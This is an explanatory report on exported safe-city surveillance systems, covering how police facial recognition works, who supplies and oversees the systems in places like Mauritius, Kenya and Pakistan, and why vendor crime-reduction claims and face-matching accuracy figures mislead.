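# Exported safe-city surveillance and the oversight of deployed AI

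## What is an exported safe-city system, and who runs it?

A safe-city system is a network of public cameras linked to a police command centre and to software that recognises faces, vehicles or behaviour. It counts as exported if its main equipment, software or financing comes from outside the country where it runs. "Safe City" is a sales label used by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for its public-safety products. Its competitor ZTE sells a similar range as "Smart City". Since the 2010s, police forces and interior ministries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and parts of Europe have bought exported systems. Some of the best-documented are in Mauritius, Buenos Aires, Belgrade, Kenya, Uganda and Pakistan.

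Exported safe-city systems are also early cases of governments buying AI from an outside company and using it on whole populations for years. Courts, auditors, journalists and campaigners have tried, with mixed success, to find out what the systems do. Their efforts left a record of what happens to oversight after the systems are in use.

### From the camera to the officer

The Royal Gibraltar Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* gives an unusually exact account of how live facial recognition works. It covers fixed cameras that run day and night at the border with Spain, the airport and Main Street, so it fits a safe-city network better than guidance for temporary deployments does. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) gives matching definitions for forces in England and Wales.

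Officers first build a watchlist, the set of faces or number plates that the software will compare with those passing the cameras. Gibraltar's list can include people wanted by the courts for the most serious class of offences, suspects, missing people at increased risk and anyone the police consider a danger to national security. The police prefer their own photographs but may use others, including pictures that people gave to a third party without expecting the police to see them. These rules are policy choices made outside the software, so an inspector who examined only the algorithm would miss much of what determines who gets stopped.

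A camera then sends live video to the software, which detects faces in each frame but does not yet identify them. The software works only in the part of the camera's view where the image is sharp enough, which the College calls the zone of recognition. Dim light, glare, rain, a hat or a downward glance can spoil the result.

Next the software converts each detected face into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It has already done the same to the watchlist pictures. It then computes a similarity score s(p, wᵢ) between the passer-by's template p and each of the N watchlist templates w₁ to w_N, and raises an alert if any score exceeds a preset threshold t. Templates are specific to the algorithm that made them, so a force that changes its algorithm has to make new templates from the original pictures.

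The score measures how alike two images are. It is not the probability that the passer-by is the wanted person, which also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Somebody has to choose the threshold t, and a lower value catches more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers. The Gibraltar police aim for no more than one false alert per thousand passers-by and say they will adjust the threshold to stay within that limit.

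The alert goes to a control room, where a trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether the match is good enough to act on. The College calls this adjudication. In Gibraltar, the officers see only the images that produced an alert, not the live feed. If the officer is satisfied, colleagues on the street may approach the person. Nobody checks the person's identity before that point. The Gibraltar police delete the templates of people who triggered no alert within 72 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days. An alert on a person who is not wanted is a false positive, whether the software, the watchlist or an officer caused the error.

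Number-plate recognition works the same way but is easier, since software can read a plate as text and look it up. Stored video also lets an investigator take a still image of an unknown person after an event and compare it with a database of known faces. Investigators can therefore use footage for searches that nobody had in mind when it was recorded.

Recognition software is only part of what a government buys. Huawei's promotional article *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* (2018) lists 4,000 high-definition cameras at 2,000 sites, 300 number-plate checkpoints, 4,500 mobile terminals and 45 radio base stations. It also lists data centres, a national command centre, a traffic centre and seven smaller command centres, but does not mention faces. Kasenally's essay *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, which the Mauritian newspaper L'Express also published, includes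 facial recognition among the project's technologies. Both accounts can be true, because face comparison is a software function that an operator can add to installed cameras, and a person looking at a camera cannot tell whether it has been added.

### The parties

The safe-city system in Mauritius involves the typical parties. The supplier, the foreign company that makes or sells the system, is Huawei. The integrator, the local firm that installs it, is the state-owned phone company Mauritius Telecom, which calls itself the project's "Technology Infrastructure provider" in *About Safe City*. The lender is the Export-Import Bank of China, and Mauritius repays the loan from public funds. The operator, the body that runs the system day to day, is the Mauritius Police Force, and the transport ministry also uses the system for traffic. The borrower, integrator and operator all belong to the same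 state, so when one of them checks another, the government is checking itself.

Other countries arrange the roles differently. In Kenya, the state hired Huawei and other Chinese firms (Jili, 2022, *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*). In Latin America, the systems tend to look local, but Al Sur, a consortium of civil-society and academic groups in the region, found Chinese, US and French companies working with local firms to provide them. Governments there most often acquired the technology through tenders, though some accepted it as a donation, and subcontracting was so common that it was unclear which company knows what.

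Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, the typical package in Africa is a soft loan from China Eximbank, for example $250 million, on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Wairagala Wakabi, who heads the Uganda-based policy group CIPESA, told CIVICUS in *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that buyers come to depend on the vendor for maintenance, upgrades and system management, and at that point the line between supplier and operator is less clear than it appears in the contract.

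Outside oversight is the ability of a body independent of the operator and supplier to find out what a system does and to have it changed or stopped. A data-protection regulator, a court, a state auditor or a parliamentary committee can have this ability. Some bodies have only part of it. For example, a newspaper can learn a great deal about a system without being able to stop it, and a regulator with the power to order a halt may never get access to the software. The officer who reviews alerts in Gibraltar's control room is a real safeguard, but isn't outside oversight because the officer works for the operator.

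Much of the world's safe-city equipment runs with little of this. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, examined eleven African countries for a report in March 2026 and found no adequate way for citizens to obtain a remedy for errors or abuse, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication. In Paraguay, the digital-rights group TEDIC has gone to court three times for basic information about face recognition. Judges rejected the first request in 2018 on national security grounds, and the two filed in 2023 also failed, according to TEDIC's *Not with my face*. By contrast, the Fugitive Facial Recognition System (SRFP) in Buenos Aires, launched in 2019, was still switched off under a court measure at the end of 2025, according to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025), an article in the newspaper Clarín.

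### How many there are

The most cited count comes from *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Its researchers searched English and Chinese sources published up to September 2019 and found 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. They counted memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and a single agreement could cover a whole country or one private housing or office development, so 73 is not the number of cities or working systems. A year earlier, Huawei had claimed 230 cities in more than 90 countries and regions, without giving a list. Because Huawei counted cities and CSIS counted agreements, neither figure can be used to correct the other.

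The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The institute's press text, which ran as Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, put their combined spending on this surveillance at $2 billion or more. Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. Together, these three account for more than half the total. The institute calls the total an undercount because it found no figures for two of the countries, its accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and governments often keep surveillance budgets secret.

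The total may also overstate what has been spent. Kasenally gave the cost of the Mauritian project as an estimated $455 million *spread over twenty years*. The institute's $456 million is very likely the same estimate. If so, part of the $2 billion "spent to date" is money that Mauritius has yet to pay. Tony Roberts, the report's co-editor, was more careful when he spoke to the magazine Jeune Afrique of nearly $2 billion in *contracts*. The ranking of countries is also uncertain. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* puts safe-city spending in Ghana, Morocco and Zambia above $250 million each, which would place Zambia ahead of Kenya.

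Roberts told Jeune Afrique that the market across Africa could reach $10 billion. Scaling the $2 billion spent by eleven countries up to all fifty-five gives exactly that figure, but this assumes that the other forty-four spend as much on average. They probably spend less, because the sample already includes Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria. However, it leaves out Ghana and Morocco, and countries are still buying. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement the day after the report came out.

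Sources disagree on how many African countries have such systems. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine and leaves out Nigeria, the largest buyer in the IDS study. Kasenally counted twelve south of the Sahara. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, counts at least fourteen states using safe-city or smart-policing schemes, and Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen governments using Huawei surveillance technology. Each author uses different criteria, and the dates differ.

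The main source for Latin America is Al Sur's 2025 study, which analysed 83 face-recognition initiatives in 15 countries. Its coordinator, Xavier Ibarreche, told Brodersen that the team rechecked the 38 initiatives from an earlier survey and added 45. The earlier survey covered nine countries, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sound alarm over facial recognition systems’ lack of transparency* (2021), so some of the apparent doubling comes from a wider search. Growth is clearer in Argentina, which had six active initiatives, up from four in 2021. Chile had the most active initiatives. These totals depend heavily on what counts as one initiative. In Brazil alone, researchers from the federal public defender's office and the research centre CESeC counted at least 376 active face-recognition projects in April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento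 facial* (2025). They estimated that the projects could be used to watch about 40 percent of the population.

These counts are skewed toward Chinese sellers, since CSIS counted only Huawei and the IDS report is subtitled "Mapping Chinese AI surveillance". Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries, and they dominate the large African packages. Firms from South Korea, Israel and the United States also sell public-space surveillance there. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) covers all kinds of surveillance technology in five African countries, including phone and internet interception. It reports contracts worth at least $1 billion a year with companies from the US, the UK, China, the EU and Israel.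 In Argentina, the Al Sur team traced the foreign technology to Cuba, Japan, France and Canada but not China, although neighboring Brazil is the region's main destination for Chinese equipment.

### Why governments buy

Huawei's account of Mauritius gives several motives for the system. Its purpose was to win other customers, so it presumably reflects what customers say they want. The first motive is crime, with recorded cases rising from 3,601 in 2012 to 5,361 in 2016. The second is emergency response, because four analogue telephones took every emergency call in the country and staff dispatched officers by hand. The police struggled to meet a target of answering within 15 seconds and dealing with the incident within 15 minutes. The existing cameras dated from 2010, and people had to review the video by eye. The underlying motives were tourism and the hope of foreign investment. A better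 call centre is a sensible thing to want, and it comes in the same package as the cameras.

Price and credit also explain much of why governments buy these systems. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes the choice of Chinese platforms to their availability and affordability, and to the hope that they will fill gaps in infrastructure and address local security threats. CSIS found that 71 percent of Huawei's agreements were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free". The same share were in middle-income countries, and CSIS concluded that income predicted adoption about as strongly as freedom did.

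*Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022) also attributes adoption to skilful outreach by vendors, many of them foreign, and to politicians' and technocrats' tendency to expect technology to solve social problems. Caeiro adds that some governments, especially authoritarian ones, wanted more social control. The IDS researchers emphasise this motive most. Wakabi points to Senegal and Zambia, which invested heavily despite a fairly low terrorist threat, and to Mozambique, where cameras have reportedly gone up in areas of strong opposition support.

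A separate dispute is whether China pushes these systems on governments or governments ask for them. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) argues that governments ask. Chinese lenders financed communications projects for authoritarian Ethiopia and for more democratic Kenya and Ghana, mostly because those governments requested them, and Gagliardone finds little proof that China imposed a model of its own. Gagliardone does not think this clears China, because money that goes only to governments strengthens them at the expense of the private companies and civil-society groups that might have balanced them. If demand does come from the buyers, oversight that restricts one exporter may only send them to another.

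### What the evidence is worth

Audits and court files deserve the most trust, because someone with legal powers compelled the operator to answer. In Mauritius, for example, Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth told parliament in August 2020 that the cameras had helped detect 101 crimes. A later judicial enquiry into the alleged murder of a political agent, Soopramanien Kistnen, revealed that footage had gone missing from the system, L'Express reported. Court evidence is still limited, because a judge examines only the question in the case, and a party's filing is an allegation until the court rules on it.

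Leaked documents rank next, or equal to them. They record what people wrote when they expected no outsider to read it, but the leaker chooses what to release and the context is often lost. Gagliardone uses files leaked by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, to show that the US National Security Agency was the first to train Ethiopia's intelligence forces in tapping online communications.

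Press investigations vary more. In Argentina, Ibarreche told Brodersen, only journalists' work could confirm some details of contracts and operation. Summaries can also introduce errors. ADF Magazine's summary of the IDS report describes the systems' lenders as "private Chinese banks", but Wakabi, who co-edited the report, describes them as state-linked, and the Export-Import Bank is an arm of the Chinese state. The magazine's publisher also has a stake in how African governments see China.

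Most of the figures on these systems come from advocacy groups and researchers close to them. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* notes that the Open Society Foundation funded the IDS report, and one of the Al Sur authors told Clarín that governments should ban face recognition for surveillance in public spaces. This doesn't make their figures wrong. Anyone with the documents can check a contract value or a list of suppliers, so these are stronger evidence than the same researchers' reading of a government's motives.

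Company material is a good source on a system's components but a poor one on its effects. Huawei has every reason to list its base stations correctly, but its crime statistics for Mauritius are inconsistent. They show cases rising by 49 percent over four years and the crime rate rising by only 12 percent, which would require the population to have grown by about a third. Suppliers also volunteer little about harm. Access Now's *Companies deploying surveillance tech in LATAM lack human rights transparency* reports that most of the companies selling in Latin America do not openly address their products' effect on human rights. Official figures need checking as well. Huawei announced 4,000 cameras for Mauritius, but Jugnauth, in a speech that the Panafrican News Agency reported in 2019, spoke of 1,542 smart surveillance cameras and 142 traffic units. The project was unfinished then, and one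 of the two figures may be a count of sites.

Safe-city systems enter the public record mostly when something goes wrong and somebody is free to report it. Uneventful use is therefore underreported, since a network that helps provincial police find stolen cars produces no lawsuits or headlines. CSIS remarked in 2019 that most news coverage was anecdotal and focused on costs. Some of the worst cases are also missing, because an operator who tracks dissidents in a country without independent courts or newspapers may leave no trace. Buenos Aires is well documented partly because a court took up the matter. Courts in Paraguay refused to, which is part of the reason its system is poorly documented. The known cases can show how oversight fails or holds, but not how often it does either.

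Malfunction is probably the least reported outcome. Gagliardone found that Chinese surveillance technology's reputation for sophistication did not match the "chaotic implementation" of the projects already in place. A command centre with half its screens not working harms few people, so campaigners don't have much reason to talk about it, and ministers don't either, because it embarrasses the government that paid for it.

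## Do the systems reduce crime as their sellers claim?

Governments that buy safe-city systems and the companies that sell them both want people to think the systems work. The figures they publish measure how accurately the software recognises faces, how efficiently the police work, or how much crime there is. Sales material tends to merge these measures, but success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. Software that matches faces almost perfectly won't identify a thief who isn't on the watchlist. Police may reach robberies in eight minutes instead of thirty without the number of robberies falling.

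Huawei has made claims about all three. In Mauritius it claimed its face recognition was more than 95 percent accurate, according to L'Express' *From biometric ID cards to Safe City cameras* (2021). That number means little without the match threshold, the size of the watchlist and the lighting. In a case study on Kenya, Huawei credited its command centre with cutting the average police response time from 30 minutes to 8, but gave no crime figure. A buyer can check claims like these fairly easily. Dispatch records show response times, and accuracy can be measured in an acceptance test, the buyer's check before final payment or launch that the installed system does what the contract promises. Huawei's best-known claim is about crime, which is much harder to check because so many other things affect it.

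### The Kenyan figure

In 2014 Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom installed a safe-city system in Nairobi and Mombasa. By 2016 it linked 1,800 cameras with 195 police stations. Huawei (2016) announced at a customer summit in Nairobi that October that crime rates had fallen by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 "in areas covered by the Safe City project", citing the Kenya Police annual report. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, traces the claim to a Huawei release from February 2016.

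The National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* (2015) gives no crime figure for the streets covered by cameras. It breaks crime down by region and county, and mentions CCTV only in its recommendations, where the police ask for more modern equipment. Huawei may have had an unpublished count for those streets, but outsiders can't check it.

They can check crime in the two cities as a whole. The 2014 counts below come from that year's police report, as cited in The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*. The 2016 to 2018 counts come from the police service's *Annual Crime Report 2016* and *Annual Crime Report 2018*. The recent counts are official figures reported in The Eastleigh Voice's *Nairobi records highest number of crimes as cases drop nationally* and The Standard's *Revealed*.

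| Year | Crimes recorded in Nairobi | Crimes recorded in Mombasa |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,929 | – |
| 2014 | 6,732 (7,288 in the 2015 report) | 2,946 |
| 2015 | 4,383 | 3,194 |
| 2016 | 4,954 | 3,034 |
| 2017 | 7,434 | 2,847 |
| 2018 | 7,128 | 3,108 |
| 2023 | 11,108 | – |
| 2024 | 9,717 | – |
| 2025 | 9,958 | – |

In 2019 CSIS compared Huawei's claim with police figures and found that crime fell less than claimed in Nairobi and rose slightly in Mombasa. Both findings hold up, but the size of the fall in Nairobi depends on the 2014 count. It is 40 percent if the count was 7,288 and 35 percent if it was 6,732. The 2016 report gives 28 percent, apparently because somebody mixed up the labels. Its 2014 total for Nairobi is the one the previous report gave for Eastern region. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* described the fall in Nairobi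 as far less than Huawei's figure, but "far less" is too strong if the correct fall is 40 percent.

Recorded crime in Nairobi dropped sharply in 2015, and the police credited the cameras, according to the Daily Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*. Recorded crime fell by only 3 percent in Nakuru, a county without the system, and rose by 4 percent nationally. But it rose by 8 percent in Mombasa, which had the same equipment. In the two cities together, recorded crime fell by 22 percent, less than half the drop Huawei claimed for the areas it covered.

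The drop didn't last either. Nairobi's count rose by half in 2017 to 7,434, about 10 percent above the 6,732 of 2014. Had the 46 percent fall lasted, the count would have been about 3,600. CSIS concluded that crime had risen above its level before installation, but this also depends on the base year. The 2017 count was 17 percent below that of 2013, the last full year before installation. Nairobi has also grown, so a higher count need not mean a higher risk for each resident. The police publish a rate per 100,000 people, but they used the same population of 3,138,369 for 2015, 2016 and 2018, so the rates for those years don't account for growth between them.

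### Huawei's defence

Huawei responded to the CSIS findings in an emailed statement to Bloomberg Businessweek. It argued that before-and-after crime statistics can mislead because its equipment greatly improves a police force's ability to analyse crime, and said that its marketing relies on information from customers. The first argument is right, but it undermines the 46 percent fall that Huawei itself published as much as it undermines the later rise. If a new system can change the statistics without changing the amount of crime, a fall in the statistics doesn't show whether crime fell.

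*Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) reports a more modest case from Adam Lane, a public affairs director at the company. Lane said that the system helps with prevention and response but can't address causes of insecurity such as poor lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality. Lane's example was the January 2019 attack by al-Shabaab militants on a Nairobi hotel, when the command centre helped to send responders and traced the attackers' vehicle. This is plausible, but it's a claim about police efficiency rather than a reduction in crime.

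Francois also quotes Thomas Lynch, an analyst at the research company IHS Markit, who said the system had "decreased crime significantly". Lynch had seen Nairobi before and after the installation but gave no figures. He had been a keynote speaker at Huawei's summit in 2016.

Huawei continued to claim that its systems reduce crime after critics had challenged this. In November 2019, a Huawei salesman told a gathering of African mayors and officials in Mombasa that a trial in one Kenyan town had lowered the crime rate by 46 percent. When a reporter asked which town, neither he nor a colleague could name it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘Our cameras will make you safe’* (2019).

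### Other success stories

CSIS found an even weaker claim in a Huawei presentation about "XX Safe City", an unnamed city. Huawei claimed that violent crime there had fallen by 15 percent, the share of cases solved by police had risen by 45 percent, emergency response times had dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and "citizen satisfaction" had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. It gave no period or source for these figures either, so they cannot be checked.

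In Mauritius, the buyer made the claim. Prime Minister Jugnauth cited 101 crimes detected with help from the cameras, but gave no estimate of how many the police would have solved without them. The 101 cases are less than 2 percent of the number Huawei reported for 2016 alone.

A Huawei case study on Belgrade described installing more than 100 cameras at 60 sites in the city, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. It illustrated the company's plans with an incident much like a real one from 2014, when a driver killed a young man in Belgrade and fled to China, where police found the suspect within three days of receiving photographs from Serbia. The story was weak evidence for the Belgrade system, because the cameras that found the driver were in China. The case study disappeared from Huawei's website after the Share Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, and other activists drew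 attention to it during their dispute with the government over the cameras' legality. Andrej Petrovski of the foundation took the removal as a sign of political embarrassment.

Pakistan has some of the clearest mismatches between claims and statistics. Islamabad's system cost about $100 million and opened in 2016 with 1,950 cameras. The police official in charge told a visiting Chinese delegation that thefts, robberies and terrorism had declined sharply soon afterwards. Bloomberg Businessweek found that robberies, burglaries and thefts fell by 6.7 percent in 2016 and by less after that, but in 2018 were 24 percent above their 2015 level. A legislative committee found half the cameras out of order, so the 2018 figures are not a fair test of working cameras. Murders, burglaries and robberies did fall in the first eight months of 2019. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but the police released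 crime figures only for the whole province of Punjab, so nobody could compare the city with its surroundings.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Crime statistics vary a lot from year to year, so a seller can pick the starting year that looks best. Measured from 2013, recorded crime in Nairobi had halved by 2015, a better result than the one Huawei advertised. Recorded crime can also change sharply in places without the system. In Kenya's Eastern region, outside the two cities that have it, police recorded a 32 percent fall in crime in 2014 and a 72 percent rise in 2015.

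An unusually high year also tends to be followed by a lower one, whatever the police do. The Daily Nation credited surveillance of buildings in Nairobi with a 36 percent drop in theft from buildings in 2015. In the police tables, that is the drop in the national count, which rose from 195 in 2013 to 352 in 2014 and then fell to 224 in 2015. Most of the drop was therefore a return from an unusually bad year, and the count was still higher than before the cameras.

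Police statistics also depend on whether people report crimes and whether officers record them. A call centre that answers promptly may lead people to report more crimes, so a good system can make crime appear to rise. A police force that has told its minister that the cameras work has a reason to record fewer crimes. Many crimes in Nairobi seem to be missing from the police figures. The county ranked 38th of Kenya's 47 for crime per head in the 2015 police count, but a 2016 survey by the polling company Ipsos put its crime rate at about twice the national average, according to The Standard's *Kiambu, Nairobi lead counties with high crime levels*.

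Cameras may also push crime into areas without them. A South African government study found that this had happened in the town of Benoni, Daily Maverick reported. Something similar may have happened around Nairobi. In neighbouring Kiambu, recorded crime rose by 7 percent in 2015 and by 26 percent in 2016. But the 2015 rise was only 319 cases, while Nairobi's count fell by more than 2,300. Even if every extra crime in Kiambu had come from Nairobi, that would explain only a small part of Nairobi's fall.

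Finally, governments usually make other changes when they install cameras. The Kenyan police listed more foot and mobile patrols, community policing and tighter security at important buildings among their measures for 2015. In March 2026 the Punjab Safe Cities Authority announced that cameras and AI had helped to cut crime in Lahore by around 74 percent, according to *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, APP. The authority also credited a joint strategy with the Lahore police and the Crime Control Department. Police commanders at a meeting reported by Dawn attributed a decline in the city's crime to sustained policing and new government initiatives. Without a comparison, it is impossible to tell how much each measure contributed.

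### A sound test

The basic remedy is to compare areas that get cameras with similar areas that don't, over the same period. Let A₀ and A₁ be the number of crimes in the covered area before and after installation, and B₀ and B₁ the same for the comparison area. Then the estimated effect is

(A₁ / A₀) ÷ (B₁ / B₀) − 1

This removes whatever affected both areas equally, such as a new patrol policy or a change in how the police record crime. It matters a lot for the Kenyan claim. If half of Nairobi's recorded crime in 2014 happened in covered areas, and crime there really fell by 46 percent, then crime in the uncovered areas must have fallen by 34 percent to produce the citywide fall of 40 percent. The estimated effect of the cameras is then 0.54 ÷ 0.66 − 1, or a fall of about 18 percent. The one-half share is only an assumption, but most plausible shares give a result much smaller than 46 percent.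 If crime moved from the covered areas to the uncovered ones, even the 18 percent estimate is too high.

The comparison works only if the areas would have had similar crime trends without the cameras, and police usually put cameras where crime is worst. A city that installs cameras in stages could avoid this problem by drawing lots for the order and using the districts still waiting as the comparison. Kenya had a similar, smaller opportunity when it planned to extend the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret. Researchers would also need several years of crime figures from before the installation, a separate count for the streets just outside the cameras' view to detect displacement, and a record of which cameras were working. *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) reported that some cameras in Lahore were out of order for more than two years after the maintenance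 company failed to perform.

Someone other than the seller, and preferably other than the police, should publish the results. A statistics office or state auditor could do it and add a survey of victims to count crimes not reported to the police. The buyer has to arrange all this before installation, because afterwards the comparison areas are gone. Jonathan Hillman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the burden of proof falls at least as much on governments as on Huawei. That seems right, since only the government can decide which streets get the system first.

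### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have run many comparisons of this kind on ordinary CCTV. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) pooled forty years of them in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* and found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens had larger falls in crime than those that only recorded.

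The College of Policing has summarised the systematic reviews by type of place. In residential areas, crime fell by 12 percent relative to the comparison areas across 16 studies, five of which individually found a significant reduction. Two of ten studies in housing complexes found a significant reduction. None of the four on public transport did, possibly because there were so few. Across 33 studies in town and city centres, the College reports no significant effect overall. Seven found that crime fell and three that it rose. Safe-city cameras are often in city centres, and more than 1,500 of Nairobi's are downtown.

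It is unclear how well this evidence applies to exported systems. They come with a staffed command centre, and active monitoring seems to work best. But Islamabad's centre has 72 screens for 1,950 cameras, or one for every 27, so the staff can watch only a fraction of the city unless software tells them where to look. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* drew on studies from England, the United States, Canada, South Korea and a few other countries. McMaster University's appraisal of the review lists none from Africa, South Asia or Latin America, although the country is missing for 39 studies. The review's search ended in 2017, so few of the schemes it covered are likely to have used face recognition.

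Appraisers disagree about how much to trust the review. McMaster scored its quality at 8 out of 11, while the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation has low confidence in it. The *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) from the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works against youth violence, relies mainly on the same review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Lahore is one of the few exported deployments that researchers have tried to evaluate formally. They used an interrupted time series, which fits the trend in crime before installation, projects it forward and measures how far later figures depart from it. They found a statistically significant fall in street crime in data from the city's emergency phone line. This method is much better than comparing two years because it accounts for existing trends. By itself, though, it can't separate the effect of the cameras from that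 of other changes at about the same time, and the number of emergency calls also depends on how willing people are to phone the police. Still, the study is some evidence that an exported system reduced crime, and it deserves more weight than the authority's 74 percent figure.

Researchers at the Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in the eleven African countries they studied, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). This is mostly because nobody has run a proper test there, so it doesn't prove that the cameras do nothing. A 10 percent reduction in crime would be invisible in statistics that swing by 30 or 70 percent a year. A lasting 46 percent reduction would be much harder to miss, and the police figures for Nairobi and Mombasa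 don't show one.

Court records should also show whether the cameras are useful. The law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) reports that the same researchers found police had secured few prosecutions through footage. Daily Maverick made a similar point about London, one of the most heavily filmed cities in the world. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, because footage can lead officers to a suspect whom the court then convicts on other evidence. Police can count those cases, much as Jugnauth did, and arrests of fugitives, which is what Buenos Aires bought its SRFP for. Such counts measure police efficiency, but are useful only alongside the number of people the system stopped by mistake.

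## What happens when a system picks out the wrong person?

A count of arrests means little without a count of the people stopped by mistake. The expected number of mistakes depends partly on the software but mostly on how rare wanted people are in the crowd.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the cameras scan N faces, and W of them belong to wanted people. The software catches wanted people at a rate t and wrongly matches everybody else at a rate f. (Earlier, t was the threshold and N the length of the watchlist. In this section the letters have these new meanings.) The system then raises W·t correct alerts and (N − W)·f false ones, so

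precision = W·t / (W·t + (N − W)·f)

If a system scans a million faces, 50 of them belonging to wanted people, with a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-match rate of 0.1 percent, it will correctly flag 45 of the 50. It will also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 999,950 people. Only 45 of its roughly 1,045 alerts will be right, a precision of about 4 percent.

This software works properly. It handles 999 of every 1,000 strangers correctly, so a seller could honestly call it 99.9 percent accurate, and it meets the Gibraltar police's limit of one false alert per thousand passers-by. False alerts are still a problem because strangers outnumber wanted people by 20,000 to one. If 500 people in the million were wanted, 31 percent of the same software's alerts would be correct at the same setting. Police will therefore get better results where they have reason to expect fugitives than at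 an ordinary commuter station.

The Argentine rights group ADC warned about false alerts in May 2019, a month after Buenos Aires launched its facial recognition system for fugitives (SRFP). ADC's *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019) cited the London police's trials of 2016 to 2018, in which 96 percent of the people flagged were not the suspects the software matched them to. Software has improved since then, but these systems scan far more strangers than wanted people, so even a low error rate can produce many false alerts.

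An operator can raise precision by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more wanted people. The rates in this table are invented to show the pattern, for a million faces of which 50 are wanted:

| Threshold | Wanted people caught (t) | Strangers matched (f) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 1% | 49 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
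| High | 70% | 0.01% | 35 | 100 | 26% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

With the threshold raised from medium to high, the system misses ten more fugitives but avoids false alerts on 900 strangers. There is no technical rule for deciding whether that is a good trade. The police get credit for the ten arrests, while the strangers suffer the consequences of the false alerts, so a force that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it low.

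A longer watchlist also produces more false matches, because the software compares each passer-by with every entry. If one comparison has a chance m of a false match and the list has L entries, a passer-by's chance of being falsely matched is f = 1 − (1 − m)^L, which is close to L·m when m is tiny. With 40,000 entries, about the size of Argentina's list of fugitives, keeping f at 0.1 percent requires m to be about one in 40 million. At a fixed threshold, doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts, so adding people wanted for minor offences raises the risk of a false alert for everyone who walks past a camera.

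The officer who reviews alerts can reject many of the false ones. If that officer rejected nine in ten false alerts and kept all the correct ones, precision in the worked example would rise from 4 to 31 percent. But the comparisons are hard, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like somebody on the list.

### What laboratory tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face-recognition algorithms. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses two error rates that fit the formula. The false positive identification rate, f, is the share of searches for unlisted people that wrongly return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for listed people that fail to find them, so t is one minus that rate. NIST states both rates for a given threshold and number of enrolled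 people.

Results in these tests keep improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells biometric systems to governments, announced in August that it had come first in every category of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also reported coming first in searches of visa and border photographs, with over 40 percent fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry. However, a buyer can't work out from rankings and relative gains how many commuters the software will flag. That requires the error rates at the threshold and list length the police will use.

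The buyer also needs test results for the kind of picture its cameras take. In a mugshot or visa photograph, a person stands still and faces the lens in even light. A street camera looks down from a pole at people who are moving, may have turned away, and may fill only a small part of the frame. The template made from such an image is less like the template from the same person's official photograph, so the similarity score falls and the software misses more wanted people. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch them will also flag more strangers. Laboratory results are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of performance on the street, and an acceptance test has to use the buyer's own cameras.

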